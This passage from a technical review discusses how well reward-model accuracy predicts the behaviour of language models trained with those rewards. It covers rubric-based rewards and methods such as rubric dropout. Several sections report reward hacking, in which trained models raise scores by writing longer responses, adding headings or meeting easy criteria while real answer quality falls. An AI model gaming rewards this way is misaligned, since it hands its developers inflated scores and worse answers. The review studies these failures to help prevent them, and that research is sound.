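InfoRM also shows why testing the reward model alone is not enough. Yang and colleagues used each reward to train a language model on maths problems, then checked the model's final answers against the correct ones. The table gives averages for five sets of problems from outside the training data.

| Reward model | Comparisons ranked correctly | Correct answers after training |
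|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked comparisons slightly better than GoalRM, another earlier method. But the language model trained with InfoRM had a share of correct answers 38.6 percentage points lower than the one trained with GoalRM, and did much worse than before training. During training, the InfoRM score diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. CausalRM did best on both measures, although it led GoalRM by only 1.1 percentage points in correct answers.

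Pathmanathan and Huang also trained language models on their reward, using two common algorithms. Gemini rated the responses as somewhat less harmful than those from models trained on the original reward, and they remained about as readable. The sparse-autoencoder study measured only rankings and leaves monitoring during policy training to future work.

With one base model, CROME raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, while RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. To test behaviour, Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write several responses to each prompt and used the reward model to select one. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the response selected with CROME 44.8% of the time and the one selected with the standard reward model 21.9% of the time; the rest were ties. This test is better evidence than ranking accuracy alone,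 but it only covered responses that the language model had already written, so it could not reveal a failure like the spinning arm.

Broader comparisons suggest that a reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences is a weak guide to how much a language model trained with it will improve. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, itself imperfect, but report similar trends when a GPT model judged the responses.

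Their explanation is that some errors matter much more than others. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores the bad one below the policy's current average, training will usually make the bad response less common anyway. A version of accuracy that ignores such errors usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Luo and colleagues' test for robots used the same comparison with the average.

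Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very rare responses have little effect, but the guarantee requires the initial probability of those responses to be exponentially small in the length of training. With enough training, a policy can still find a response that it almost never wrote at first.

A reward model's accuracy better predicts the behaviour of the language model trained with it when the accuracy test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on language models trained with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the language models' quality, while their accuracy on a benchmark designed for cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

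It also helps to check why a reward model prefers a response. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. On one benchmark, the reward models' accuracy correlated at 0.366 with the performance of models trained with them, while a score that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.947. Part of the gap may come from the choice of reward models. Their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes it hard to predict performance from accuracy.

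The size of a reward model can affect a language model's behaviour in ways that the reward model's accuracy does not show. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench was a useful guide overall, but a reward model with a higher score did not always produce a better language model.

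Which reward model is best can also depend on when training stops. In one comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. By then, a language model trained with the unmodified judge had a rating of 542.

### Rewards built from explicit criteria

Some developers avoid an opaque reward by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides whether a response meets each one. The reward is

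R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight that the rubric gives it. This is again a weighted sum of named features, so a developer can add or remove one.

Long rubrics can still omit important criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Around 90% reward a response for including something, and fewer than 9% check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria that check for errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

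Extra criteria can also hide a failure on an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. For example, if a medical answer loses 5 points for omitting an urgent warning but gains 6 for headings, a summary and a polite tone, training will favour it over an answer that has the warning but none of those extras.

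In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) temporarily removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and scored all the responses to a prompt on the rest. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

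Without dropout, both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Questions | Peak without dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, about half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
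| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. A developer who could use the stronger judge would have gained more by stopping training at the peak than by adding dropout, especially on the science questions. The peak scores are slightly too high because each is the best of about 30 checks, but that can't explain the 10-point gap on science between the peak and the later dropout score. Each condition had only one training run.

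Which criteria are dropped matters as well as how many. If two criteria are nearly the same and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, so at least one usually remains and still rewards the same shortcut. At every model size, dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. On the medical questions, removing about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

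Unlike pruning, dropout removes criteria only temporarily, and each one returns in later steps. On average, dropout changes only the scale of the reward differences between responses, and the training algorithm cancels that scale. A criterion that rewards tidy headings therefore keeps its relative weight, although a response that relies on headings alone gets a less consistent reward.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) select and weight criteria by how informative they are. They borrow a model from educational testing in which each question has a difficulty and a strength of association with the student's ability. Here, criteria replace the questions and response quality replaces ability. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the average score on four sets of criteria by 1.7 points, and the paper reports that the method can reduce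 the number of requests to the judge.

This could reduce the influence of a criterion unrelated to the others, but it assumes all the criteria reflect the same underlying quality. If good answers in the data also tend to have tidy headings, the headings will look informative, as the ball did in the ranking of features by correlation. A crucial criterion that varies independently of the rest could look uninformative.

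### What could take the place of held-out demonstrations

For a language model, the equivalent of a demonstration is a response written by an expert. The developer would need to train the language model on the reward, have it answer new prompts, and compare its answers with the experts'. As with the kitchen robot, scoring the recorded responses would not be enough.

The comparison could begin with feature counts, such as length, the number of headings and the number of factual claims. *Rubric Dropout* reports that in the science run without dropout, every response late in training reached the length limit. Comparing the average length of responses with that of expert answers would probably have revealed the problem without a judge. However, such counts cover only features that someone thought to measure, and a longer answer is not necessarily worse.

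Two of the experiments above also check the trained model's behaviour, but not against expert responses. Yang and colleagues' check of final maths answers does not depend on the reward, but it requires questions with known answers and does not assess the explanation. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* can assess open-ended answers, and because it graded them throughout training, its grades could also be used to decide when to stop. But it cost 20 times as much as the training judge and may share some of its faults.

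A developer could also build a rubric the way ALGAE builds a reward, adding a criterion only when the trained model's answers differ from the experts' in a way that matters. Each addition would require another training run, and someone would have to decide which differences matter, because two good answers to the same question can have little wording in common.
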